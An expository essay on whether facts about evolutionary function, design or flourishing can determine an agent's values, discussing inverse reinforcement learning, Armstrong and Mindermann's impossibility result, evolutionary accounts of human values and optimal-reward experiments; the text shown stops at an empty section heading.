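# Can facts about function, design or flourishing tell us what an agent values?

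## What behaviour leaves open, and what a functional fact would have to settle

People work out what others want largely by watching what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and since about 2000 computer scientists have tried to automate this kind of inference with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program observes the choices of a person, an animal or a machine and searches for a goal that would explain them. An agent's behaviour depends both on what it wants and on how well it pursues it, but the observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who eats cake every evening may love cake, or may want to eat less of it and keep failing.

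To tell these cases apart, the observer needs a further assumption about the agent. Functional facts might supply it. These are facts about what things are for, such as what evolution shaped an appetite to do, what a designer built a device to do, or what a creature of a certain kind needs in order to live well. They are appealing because biologists and engineers seem able to establish many of them without consulting anyone's wishes. Hearts are for pumping blood, and a heart that cannot pump is defective, whatever its owner thinks. If facts of the same sort held for desires and decisions, they might show which of a person's actions express her values and which are malfunctions. Whether they can do this is a question for the philosophy of biology and of mind as much as for machine learning.

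### Policies, planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the sharpest statement of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by its policy, reward function and planner. The policy, π, is the full description of what the agent does in every situation. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for actions it wants more. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π, and it includes all the agent's skill, laziness, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair when together they produce exactly the observed policy.

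Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer has complete knowledge of the agent's policy and environment. The observer can therefore already predict everything the agent will do, and would learn nothing from watching longer. The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

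The proof takes two lines. Let p be the planner that returns π no matter which reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

This proof is trivial, but it shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Behaviour hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function. Theorems of this type are called "no free lunch" theorems because they show that a method cannot succeed without assumptions suited to its problem.

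Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner ignores its input and always returns π, and the reward function is 0 everywhere. The agent wants nothing and just behaves.
- The greedy planner with a reward for compliance. The planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function pays 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other. The agent is perfectly rational and wants precisely to do what it does.
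- The anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the previous one with a minus sign. The agent wants the reverse of everything it does and fails at every step.

The last two are compatible. The compliance reward is highest exactly where the action matches π, so the greedy planner returns π. In the anti-greedy pair the two minus signs cancel, so that planner also returns π.

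A toy case from Armstrong's informal presentation of the result suggests that the problem arises with sensible descriptions of an agent as well as silly ones. An agent presses one button over and over. If an outside observer presses a control button, the agent switches to a different button, and another press of the control switches it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the control overrides its will. Perhaps it wanted to press the second all along and the control frees it from some constraint. Or perhaps the control changes what it enjoys. Each explanation would make sense for some real intervention on a person (coercive surgery, release from a social obligation, a change of taste), and the agent's complete algorithm fits all three.

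The ambiguity also makes it harder to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a robot whose reward signal may be corrupt in any way. In this setting, the agent's loss is the shortfall from the best an assistant could have done. The theorem implies that whatever the assistant does for an agent of unknown rationality, under some reward function the loss is at least half the largest that any course of action could cause. If the assistant stocks a kitchen for someone who may want only cake or only fruit, filling the shelves with cake risks the largest loss. Stocking half cake and half fruit causes half that loss either way, and no other mix has a better worst case.

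### Ana, cake and fruit

A small numerical example shows how little behaviour pins down even in a model with only three unknowns. Ana has dessert every evening and can take cake or fruit. She takes cake 9 times in 10. Write ΔR for R(cake) minus R(fruit), the amount by which she values cake over fruit, with a negative number meaning that she values fruit more. Suppose that the odds of her choosing cake are

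odds(cake : fruit) = exp(β(ΔR + b)).

Here β, her reliability, measures how closely her choices follow what moves her, and b is a pull towards temptation that affects her choice but is not part of what she values. The planner consists of β and b. The reward function enters only through ΔR.

Her odds are 9 to 1, so β(ΔR + b) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. This is one equation with three unknowns, so every combination of β, b and ΔR that satisfies ΔR = 2.20/β − b fits her behaviour equally well.

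| β | b | ΔR | What this makes of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.20 | She prefers cake and usually takes what she prefers |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.39 | She prefers cake far more strongly but chooses carelessly |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0 | She has no preference, and the pull does all the work |
| 1 | 3 | −0.80 | She prefers fruit, and temptation outweighs the preference |
| −1 | 0 | −2.20 | She prefers fruit and systematically picks what she wants less |

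The last row is a noisy relative of the anti-greedy pair and looks absurd. The row with b = 3 does not. Plenty of people would describe themselves that way, and a friend who took the description seriously would stop bringing cake, while a friend who believed the top row would bring more. (The theorem concerns policies that choose one action per situation, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their set-up can also represent pseudo-random behaviour. The units of ΔR are arbitrary: halving ΔR and b while doubling β changes nothing.)

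Watching Ana in more situations may not be enough to separate what she values from the pull of seeing cake. Suppose the cake is put in a drawer and she now takes it only 31 times in 100, so that the log-odds fall to about −0.80. Two explanations fit this equally well. She may have preferred fruit by 0.80 all along, with the sight of cake adding a pull of 3 towards it. Or there may be no pull, and she may value cake more when it is on display, so that ΔR is 2.20 when the cake is on the table and −0.80 when someone has to fetch it. To choose the first explanation, an observer must already assume that whether cake is visible makes no difference to its value for Ana, which is probably true but can't be inferred from her choices.

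Varied environments do help with the standard ambiguities of IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments let a learned reward function transfer to a new setting even where the data do not identify it fully. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching an optimal agent in enough environments resolves these ambiguities. But they argue that varied environments need not separate an agent's reward function from its planning errors, because the agent may plan badly in every environment.

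IRL methods usually fix the planner in advance. Most current ones assume noisy rationality, which means that an agent picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For Ana, this means setting b = 0 and β to some positive value, which gives the top row of the table. Even then, her behaviour does not fully determine her reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that a noisily rational agent's behaviour fixes its reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", an adjustment that depends on the situation and leaves every choice unchanged. The simplest example is raising Ana's reward for cake and for fruit by the same amount. This is mostly harmless, since it doesn't change which dessert she prefers.

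The assumption of noisy rationality is the more serious problem, and a good fit is no evidence for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance of occurring can be described as noisily optimal for some reward function. If the agent's choices are not noisily rational, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. For example, if Ana fought temptation every evening, the method would still produce a clean estimate of 2.20.

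Ana's beliefs are also unknown. She might take cake because she thinks the fruit is wax. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour identifies an agent's model of the world, including how the agent thinks other variables relate to reward, and treats that model as only partly identifiable too. The formula above assumes that Ana knows what is on the table. Without that assumption, more pairs would be compatible with her behaviour.

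### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists generally favour the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising argument is that simplicity does not favour "Ana likes cake" over "Ana hates cake and always gets it wrong".

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it turns out to be. Applying its planner to its reward function yields the policy, and this takes one short instruction. Another short instruction turns the policy into the indifferent planner, or into the reward function that pays for compliance. So a program for any of the degenerate pairs need be only slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. With K for complexity, and (p, R) for any compatible pair,

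K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant that covers the extra instructions. The same bound holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. However complicated Ana may be, c stays the same.

A similar argument applies to reversing any pair of planner and reward function. If we negate the reward function and have the planner flip the sign of the reward before planning, the policy stays the same and the program grows by a couple of symbols. So if "Ana wants cake and pursues it with the following biases" is a simple account of her, "Ana wants to avoid cake and pursues that aim backwards, with the following biases" is almost as simple.

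Both results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct description of Ana has the code "0" and every other description is millions of symbols long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a language in which the basic steps (apply a planner, flip a sign, search for a maximum) all have short programs. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet that condition. To build a language that favours the correct description, someone would already have to know which description is correct.

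Other measures of simplicity do not do much better. Penalising running time as well as length does not count against the indifferent pair, which runs no slower than the policy. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also survive, provided that the planner can read the program for the reward function. Penalising only a complex reward function favours the pair with zero reward, and penalising only a complex planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex removes all three degenerate pairs, but still allows a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

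The results so far are proved, given a suitable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for a stronger claim, which they label a conjecture. It says that any reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about when someone is being rational, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, an observer who prefers simpler pairs would favour the degenerate ones over any reasonable one.

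They offer three arguments. First, human bias is intricate. Irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods (psychologists call this anchoring), and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable planner has to contain a lot of detail. Second, judgements about bias are contingent. Americans and Indians explain the same conduct differently. When psychologists gave people a famous puzzle about gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

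The first argument doesn't establish the conjecture, which requires a reasonable pair to be more complex than the policy it generates. A human policy is itself enormously complex, so a reasonable pair could be intricate and still be the shortest way of generating it. The argument from contingency comes closer to showing a difference in complexity. A reasonable pair determines both what Ana will do and how far each of her choices falls short of her own goals, and the policy doesn't include the second. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) express the same thought in terms of information by noting that an observer who knows the policy is still uncertain about the planner and the reward function. But extra content does not always require a longer program. If some short program could compute a person's errors from her policy, there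 would be no significant difference in complexity. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists.

One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS also called the complexity assumption in the submitted draft strong and unjustified, though the reply persuaded them (NIPS 2018). The same reviewer thought the no-free-lunch part added little to Everitt and colleagues, and regarded the failure of simplicity as the real contribution. That seems fair. But whether behaviour needs supplementing does not depend on the conjecture. Even if a reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its reversal would be only a few symbols longer, which is a weak basis for deciding whether Ana wants the cake.

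### Normative assumptions

If people had only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to go on, they could not agree about one another's wants as often as they do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share further assumptions, which they call normative. A normative assumption favours some compatible pairs over others and cannot be deduced from behaviour, though it need not be moral. For example, "People who say they regret a choice usually made a mistake" is a normative assumption, and it counts against the top row of Ana's table if she sighs after every slice. Without that assumption, her sigh is just more behaviour, which some planner would produce in a woman who loves cake and enjoys sighing.

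Many judgements of irrationality rest on assumptions of this kind. *Normative assumptions* notes that nobody finds it irrational to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because time of day is allowed to matter. It then compares three versions of anchoring. In the original experiment, people offer more for a product after they hear a high but irrelevant number, and almost everyone calls this a bias. In the second version, the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead, and compliments raise the price the buyer offers. That looks less like a bias. In the third, the whole exchange is broadcast to the world, and paying more to a polite seller begins to look sensible. The shift in behaviour could be identical in all three versions, but observers judge it differently because they have a view about which features of a situation a person could reasonably care about.

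Formal tests of rationality also leave open what an agent values. The standard demonstration that someone is irrational is a money pump, a series of trades the person accepts that leaves them with the same goods and less money. A commenter on the essay replies that the person might enjoy trading, in which case they are paying for a pastime.

One of Armstrong's readers argued that a few obvious normative assumptions would be enough to learn a person's values from behaviour. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, so he thought any reward function that ranked the stabbing higher could be ruled out. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but he worried about how many remain. He thought that by the time an observer has excluded all the bad ones, the observer has more or less written out the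 right one by hand. The two never settled how much a few constraints would narrow the options, and it seems that only a worked-out proposal could answer that. But even the sandwich example depends on a normative assumption, that people rarely do the opposite of what they most want when the stakes are high. Gorman and Armstrong make the general point in machine-learning terms, saying that learning values cannot be "unsupervised", with behaviour as the only input, and that someone has to supply at least a few labels.

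### Kinds of function

Functional facts are candidates for those labels. They go beyond the policy, since two agents that behave identically in every situation could have different histories, makers or needs. The theorem does not exclude them because it concerns inference from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves allow, with an example from poker, that inspecting an agent's algorithm might reveal wants that its behaviour leaves open. But "function" has several meanings, and a claim that holds for one can easily fail for another.

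In one sense, to say what a trait is for is to explain why it exists. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru traces the modern form of this view to a 1973 essay by the philosopher Larry Wright, with later versions by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. On the biological reading, a trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection favoured that trait in the bearer's ancestors. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals today have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. A trait can have a function in this sense without fulfilling it. Sperm are there to fertilise eggs, for example, although very few ever do. Nor is a lucky benefit a function. Smoking once saved Bertrand Russell's life by putting him in the section of a plane where the passengers survived a crash, but nobody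 supposes that this is what smoking is for.

It can be hard to tell a trait's function from its history, though. Ostriches have wings partly because their distant ancestors' wings were good for flying, yet ostrich wings are no longer for flight. Capraru thinks no earlier theory of this type explains how a trait can lose a function that helped bring it into existence.

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed a sense of function that doesn't depend on history. A part's causal-role function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. *Rethinking Biological Functions* uses the heart again: its contraction has a causal-role function simply because it plays a role in circulation. The drawback is that an investigator can choose the system and the capacity, so the thumping of a heart has a causal role in a doctor's diagnosis, and Ana's sweet tooth has one in the local bakery's finances.

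In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) try to define functions by what parts do now, while avoiding this freedom of choice. They start from systems that maintain themselves, with living things as the main example. A part's organisational function is what it currently contributes to maintaining the whole system, which in turn maintains the part. The stomach digests food, which keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the stomach alive. They claim that this identifies the standard for each part "in a non-arbitrary way", because the system's persistence depends on the part meeting that standard.

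Capraru objects that some functions do not serve the system that contains the trait. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* changes the behaviour of infected mice in a way that spreads the parasite but does not benefit the mice. Sperm pose a similar problem because they contribute to the next generation rather than to the body that made them. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, apply the organisational account to functions that reach across generations. Critics reply that the account can include these functions only by becoming a theory about history after all.

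An artefact's designed purpose is what its maker intended it to do. A fire alarm is for warning of dangerous fires, even if none occurs in the thirty years it hangs on the ceiling. People also use the word "design" where there was no designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* gives the example that eagles' wings are "(naturally) designed for soaring", which is a claim about natural selection, or about how well wings suit the task. It would be a claim about designed purpose only if somebody had intended the wings for soaring.

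Flourishing applies to whole creatures, not their parts. A creature flourishes when it lives well as a member of its kind. An ostrich that runs fast, feeds itself and raises chicks is flourishing even though it cannot fly, whereas an eagle that could not fly would be faring badly. The standard therefore depends on a reference class, the group of organisms against which an observer judges performance normal or defective.

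### Three tests

None of these facts is about planners or reward functions. An observer needs a bridge assumption, a rule that connects functional facts to values, to get from "this appetite evolved to secure energy" to "Ana values cake" or "Ana is making a mistake". Any proposal to infer values from function therefore combines a functional fact with a bridge assumption, and it should pass three tests.

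A fact passes the narrowing test if, together with its bridge, it excludes some compatible pairs. For Ana, it must exclude part of the surface ΔR = 2.20/β − b, ideally the part where ΔR has the wrong sign. Suppose biology could show that Ana's craving for sugar is a malfunction in a world full of cake, and the bridge assumption treats malfunctions as part of the planner. Then b is greater than 0. But if β = 1 and b = 1, she still prefers cake by 1.20, and with the same β the inferred preference reverses only when b exceeds 2.20. A fact that shows there is a bias, but not how large it is, therefore doesn't show what she wants.

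A functional fact passes the independence test if someone can establish it without already knowing the agent's values. We can show that a fire alarm is in error when it goes off over burnt toast by appealing to what its manufacturer intended. This works because the relevant values belong to the manufacturer, whom we can ask. It wouldn't help us work out the manufacturer's own values, because it relies on knowing them already. An account of flourishing can fail the test in a similar way. If it gives health more weight than pleasure, an observer needs some basis for that ranking, and if the basis is that Ana cares more about her health, the account has assumed the values it was supposed to identify.

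The authority test requires a reason to treat the functional standard as the right one for judging what this agent values. Capraru, following Millikan, uses "norm" for any measure from which things can depart, even a numerical average, and says that the norms governing hearts "are not prescriptive". A man of below-average height has departed from a norm without making a mistake. The selected effects of Ana's appetite may set only this kind of norm. Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider treating biases as good solutions to ancestral problems, but object that people's goals are not evolution's.

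One reader's reply to Armstrong's puzzle about the button-pressing agent does well on two of the tests but leaves the third open. The reader argued that the puzzle has no answer only because Armstrong left out the biology. If the agent's evolutionary fitness falls whenever the control button makes it switch, then the control has damaged it, and its original preference is the real one. If fitness stays the same, the control has changed what the agent wants. This does narrow the options, and a biologist could in principle measure fitness without knowing what the agent cares about. But the reply gives no reason why an agent's values should follow its fitness. A person who takes a vow of celibacy drastically lowers her fitness, yet few would conclude from this alone that she didn't want to take the vow.

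## The view that evolution defines human values and human errors

Evolutionary theory can explain a vow of celibacy without treating it as a mistake. Natural selection left people with many separate motives, including sexual desire, affection for relatives and a wish for the respect of a group, and in some people the last of these outweighs the others. An evolutionary account can therefore hold that a person values whatever her evolved motives aim at, rather than whatever increases her fitness, and that she is most likely to go wrong where her surroundings differ from the ones in which those motives evolved.

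Roger Dearnaley, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), defends a view of this kind in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025). He wants a definition of "human values" that people could give to a system whose task is to learn them. He takes it from evolutionary psychology, which explains mechanisms of the mind by the problems they solved for our ancestors. One existing theory would then cover both what people want and when their wants mislead them, without anyone having to settle the foundations of ethics first.

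### Wanting fitness and having evolved wants

The claim that people want reproductive fitness is easy to confuse with the claim that people want what their adaptations make them want. Reproductive fitness is success in passing on one's genes, whether through one's own children or through relatives who share those genes. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of what it did for earlier generations. The first claim identifies the reward function R with fitness, while the second identifies R with the output of inherited mechanisms, which raised fitness on average in the past but may lower it now.

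In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues for the second claim, drawing on a 1992 essay by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. He uses taste buds as his example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and badly needed, and people who liked them tended to leave more descendants. Those descendants inherited taste buds connected to circuits that make a person want more of the food that set them off. These circuits don't represent descendants, or even calories, and they work the same way in a city full of cheap chocolate. Yudkowsky writes that nobody who deliberately aimed at spreading their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is an exaggeration, since one cookie does little harm, but the way many people eat is hard to reconcile with that aim.

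He also distinguishes four things that the word "purpose" conflates. The cause of Ana's taste for sugar is the long line of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced. Its physical make-up is the sensor and its circuits. Its consequences today may include poor health. Of these three, only the physical make-up is in Ana. The fourth is the meaning that eating cake has for her, which Yudkowsky leaves to her own moral philosophy.

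People sometimes knowingly act against their reproductive fitness, so we can't rescue the first claim by saying that they maximise the fitness they expect and that modern surroundings give them false expectations. If that were so, the right information should change what they do. *Evolutionary Psychology*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes a man and a woman who meet in a bar and spend the night together. He likes her clear complexion, which would once have been a sign of fertility, and doesn't mind that it comes from make-up. He uses a condom because he doesn't want children, and he knows it prevents reproduction, so his behaviour can't be explained as an attempt to reproduce based on a false belief.

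An account of values needs the second claim for another reason. If R were fitness, an observer would have to count contraception, the adoption of unrelated children and much modern leisure as bad planning. An observer who finds mistakes almost everywhere can learn little about which of Ana's choices express her values. The second claim also does better on the authority test, since Ana's adaptations at least operate in her and help produce the wanting that the observer hopes to identify.

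### Values as adaptations about outcomes

Dearnaley defines human values as the evolved adaptations that concern which outcomes people prefer. His examples include a liking for flowers, seashores, temperatures around 75°F and honesty. He says the liking for flowers presumably evolved because flowers marked good places to gather food. The definition also covers evolved compromises, such as fairness, that let people live together. His other motives alone would make him want all the money in every bank vault in town, but these compromises include his sense that almost none of it is his.

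He presents all this as description. When he writes that people "should" do something, he usually means that humans, for evolutionary reasons, tend to judge that they should. This avoids David Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is", and it suits the present question, since whether Ana values cake is also a descriptive question. But it doesn't fully explain what gives her inherited motives their authority. Ana also has learned habits and deliberate resolutions, and anyone inferring her values needs a reason to put her inherited motives ahead of those.

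The adaptations also don't amount to a complete reward function. Dearnaley says that the machinery behind our moral intuitions yields only an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. A reward function is compatible with the ordering if it gives the higher number to the better outcome in every ranked pair. Suppose Ana's adaptations rank both cake and fruit above going hungry but don't rank cake against fruit. Two of the six possible strict orders of these outcomes are compatible, one with cake at the top and one with fruit. A fuller ordering would rule out far more. For instance, it would exclude a reward function that rewarded only paperclips, because human extinction comes near the bottom on any evolved scale, but very many reward functions would still be compatible.

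A commenter objected that human values conflict, and that opinion on contested political questions looks closer to an even split than to consensus. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what the great majority share. Some disagreements might even come from a shared adaptation whose effects depend on circumstances. If people who grow up in a society under threat reliably give more weight to social cohesion, that tendency could itself be one of our values. This reply protects the definition but makes it less informative, because an observer most needs help where people differ. It also leaves open how values defined for the species apply to an individual. Dearnaley has not specified what should happen if, say, 2 to 4 per cent of people carry different variants of the relevant genes, and Ana might be one of them.

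### Mismatch as a theory of error

Evolutionary psychologists explain the planner's mistakes as mismatch, where a trait misfires because the present environment differs from the one in which it was selected. Dearnaley takes the original environment to be that of middle-stone-age hunter-gatherers on the African savannah and the southern coast. He argues that human motives fit farming less well, and industrial life even less well, because society has changed faster than those motives could evolve.

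To find a mismatch, an investigator identifies the trait, works out which regularity made it useful and checks whether that regularity still holds. Sweet food used to provide energy that was scarce. In a town with a bakery, it often provides more energy than people need, so the investigator predicts that a taste for sweetness will cause trouble. The investigator can make this prediction before anyone regrets what they ate, which is an advantage over waiting for Ana to sigh. The view also has a fair chance of passing the independence test, since biologists can measure diets and their effects on the body without asking what anyone values.

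But mismatch is a failure relative to fitness. If a person's values are her adaptations about outcomes, then a taste for sugar is one of her values, however badly it serves her. Dearnaley calls such tastes "maladaptive values", and he turns to people's considered wishes to decide what to do about them. So the taste for sugar, the standard example for both his definition of values and his theory of error, is a value under the first and a fault under the second.

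He is less hesitant about tribalism. The same commenter warned that deriving values from evolutionary psychology would favour it. Dearnaley replied that the habit of assuming tribes are small has become maladaptive in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, so it now makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying each other at that moment. Dearnaley uses the mismatch here to correct an evolved motive, but with sugar he leaves open whether the motive should be respected or overruled. Evolutionary theory doesn't explain why the two should be treated differently, since both motives are old and both are poorly suited to present conditions.

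The mismatches are also hard to find. Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology is nowhere near mature enough to give a detailed account of human values, and that much of it consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses", which are easier to propose than to test. He claims to offer only a definition of the target and a field in which to start looking. Completing the project would mean more or less solving evolutionary psychology, and probably neurology and psychology too. This doesn't refute him, since a definition can be correct before anyone can apply it, but an observer can't yet use it to learn much about Ana.

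An evolutionary approach does not determine which evolutionary explanation is right. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, describe evolutionary psychology as a framework for generating theories. Researchers who accept all of its usual commitments still give competing explanations of why the wording of a reasoning task affects how well people do. Nettle and Scott-Phillips also describe a "grain problem", which is that it is unclear whether avoiding predators and finding a mate are two adaptive problems or two instances of the single problem of maximising fitness. Evolutionary psychologists usually assume that the mind has one specialised mechanism for each problem that biologists study separately, but selection need not have divided the mind that way. This matters for an account of values because the grain determines how many separate wants a person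 has and what each of them is for.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Dearnaley's definition doesn't include a procedure for deriving a reward function from a selection history, but a model from computer science provides something close to one. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) ask which reward function would give the highest fitness to a creature that learns by reinforcement. Such a creature tries actions, receives a reward signal and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In an animal, the brain produces this signal, and evolution settled which events trigger it.

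Their learner plays the part of the planner p. It lives in an environment drawn from some range of environments, and a fitness function F gives a score to its whole life history h. For a given learner, the best reward function is

R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)],

where E stands for the average over the environments the creature might meet and over the accidents of a life in each. Evolution appears here as a search over reward functions, and each creature's own learning as a second search inside the first.

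One candidate for R rewards the creature only for fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that R* can never do worse than this candidate, since R* is the best of a set that includes it. R* can do better because the creature is limited. With unlimited time, a stable world and adequate perception, a creature could learn to maximise fitness from rewards for fitness alone. A real creature may die before it learns this, or lack the senses to find out what works, so rewards for useful intermediate steps can help it do better. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. For creatures that don't fully understand the world, "there is evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions" such as eating and having sex. The model makes precise the claim that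 people want what their adaptations make them want. The creature pursues R*, and F explains why it has that reward function.

### Hunger and thirst on a grid

The 2009 paper illustrates this with a simulated creature that needs food and water. It lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Food sits in one corner and water in another, and their locations change at random between simulated lives but not within one. At each step the creature can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the creature needs water again after about ten steps on average.

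Singh and colleagues allowed the reward to depend only on whether the creature was hungry and whether it was thirsty. That gives four combinations, each with a reward between −1 and 1. They tried 3,240 such reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, tuning the learning rate and the amount of random exploration separately for each one. The best reward function they found was this:

| State of the creature | Fitness gained | Best reward |
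|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The main result is in the first two rows, where fitness is zero but the reward is 0.04 lower when the hungry creature is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04. A creature rewarded too much for not being thirsty stayed hydrated but ate too little. With the best reward, it learned to go back and forth between food and water. Relief from thirst was already rewarding, so the creature did not have to discover through long experience that drinking eventually leads to meals.

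The gap between fitness and reward can be much wider. In an experiment from the 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Each worm adds one point of fitness. When planning, the bird wrongly assumes that its current observations include everything relevant, so it expects worms where it has found them before. Birds rewarded only for eating averaged about 1.1 worms in a lifetime, and birds that moved at random averaged 60.5. Birds with the best reward function averaged 408.7. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that these birds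 mainly wanted worms from the fact that they were selected only for eating them.

These tiny artificial worlds show that selection for one thing can favour a reward for something else, but they don't show how often this happened in human evolution.

The model also separates two kinds of value that Dearnaley's definition does not clearly separate. The evolved reward reflects what stays the same across environments, such as the fact that thirst prevents eating. The creature has to learn what differs from life to life, such as where the water is. It does this by learning a value function, an estimate of how much reward each situation will eventually lead to. Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* identifies human values with mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which makes them learned. A participant in the forum exchange *Could you clarify what you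 mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?* goes further and doubts that the genome specifies much of the detail. On that view, human values are mostly what learning produces from fairly simple reward signals. If either is right, Ana's genes may explain why she likes sweetness, but her own past has to explain her attachment to cake in particular, which evolution would influence only indirectly.

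### What the inference requires

To use the model to infer a creature's reward function from its selection history, an investigator has to know F as well as the range of environments, the learner's abilities and the set of reward functions that evolution could have produced. The experimenters knew all of this because they had built the simulations.

The fitness function F alone does not determine which rewards are best. In another experiment, the creature had to open boxes to get food. Singh and colleagues ran it once with food available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, and once with a life of 20,000 steps in which food appeared only in the second half. F was the same in both versions, but the best rewards differed. With food always available, the hungry creature got a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open. When food came late, it got −0.01, which was still better than the −0.05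 it got otherwise. The best rewards encouraged playing with boxes in both versions, but the amounts depended on what a typical life was like.

We may be able to infer the sign of a reward, but not its size, from general knowledge of the past. Anyone who knew that thirst prevents eating could have guessed that the hungry creature should dislike thirst. To arrive at 0.04, they would also have needed to know the layout of the grid, how fast thirst returns and how the creature learns. Nettle and Scott-Phillips defend evolutionary psychology's assumptions about the ancestral world as mostly uncontentious, such as that there were gravity, males and females, and plants and animals. These assumptions may support the claim that people evolved to like sugar. But they don't show how strong that liking is compared with everything else a person cares about, and a choice between two desserts depends on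 that comparison.

Knowledge of the learner matters most. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal argument implies that a creature with a reversed planner and −R* would behave exactly like the normal creature with R*, and so would have the same fitness. Selection therefore cannot favour either pair unless one takes fewer resources to run. The model excludes the reversed pair only because the experimenters already know whether the learner seeks or avoids reward. With Ana, that knowledge would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from studying how reward signals in the brain change behaviour. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) identifies a similar gap, arguing that evolutionary theory cannot by itself supply a formal account of agency. Singh and colleagues' model, for example, starts from an agent that the experimenters have already specified.

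Even when we know how the agent learns, several reward functions can score equally well. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the bird's behavior, so the search in that experiment needed to cover only the ratio between the two weights. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how an ideal agent behaves, but it can change how a limited learner does. In the hungry-thirsty world, reward functions that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues think this is because the creature starts out expecting roughly zero from every action. If hunger carries a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it explores. So some of the numbers in R* may be there to help the creature learn, and it would be odd to treat them as a record of what it cares about.

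The last two rows of the table are another reason for caution. Taken literally, they mean that a creature that has just eaten is better off thirsty. Singh and colleagues set these states aside because they occur so rarely. Their rarity probably also explains the strange numbers, since selection does little to shape a reward that hardly affects the course of a life. If human motives are like this, we should expect the evolutionary account to be least informative about outcomes that our ancestors seldom met, such as a shop full of cake.

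### Ana's taste for sugar

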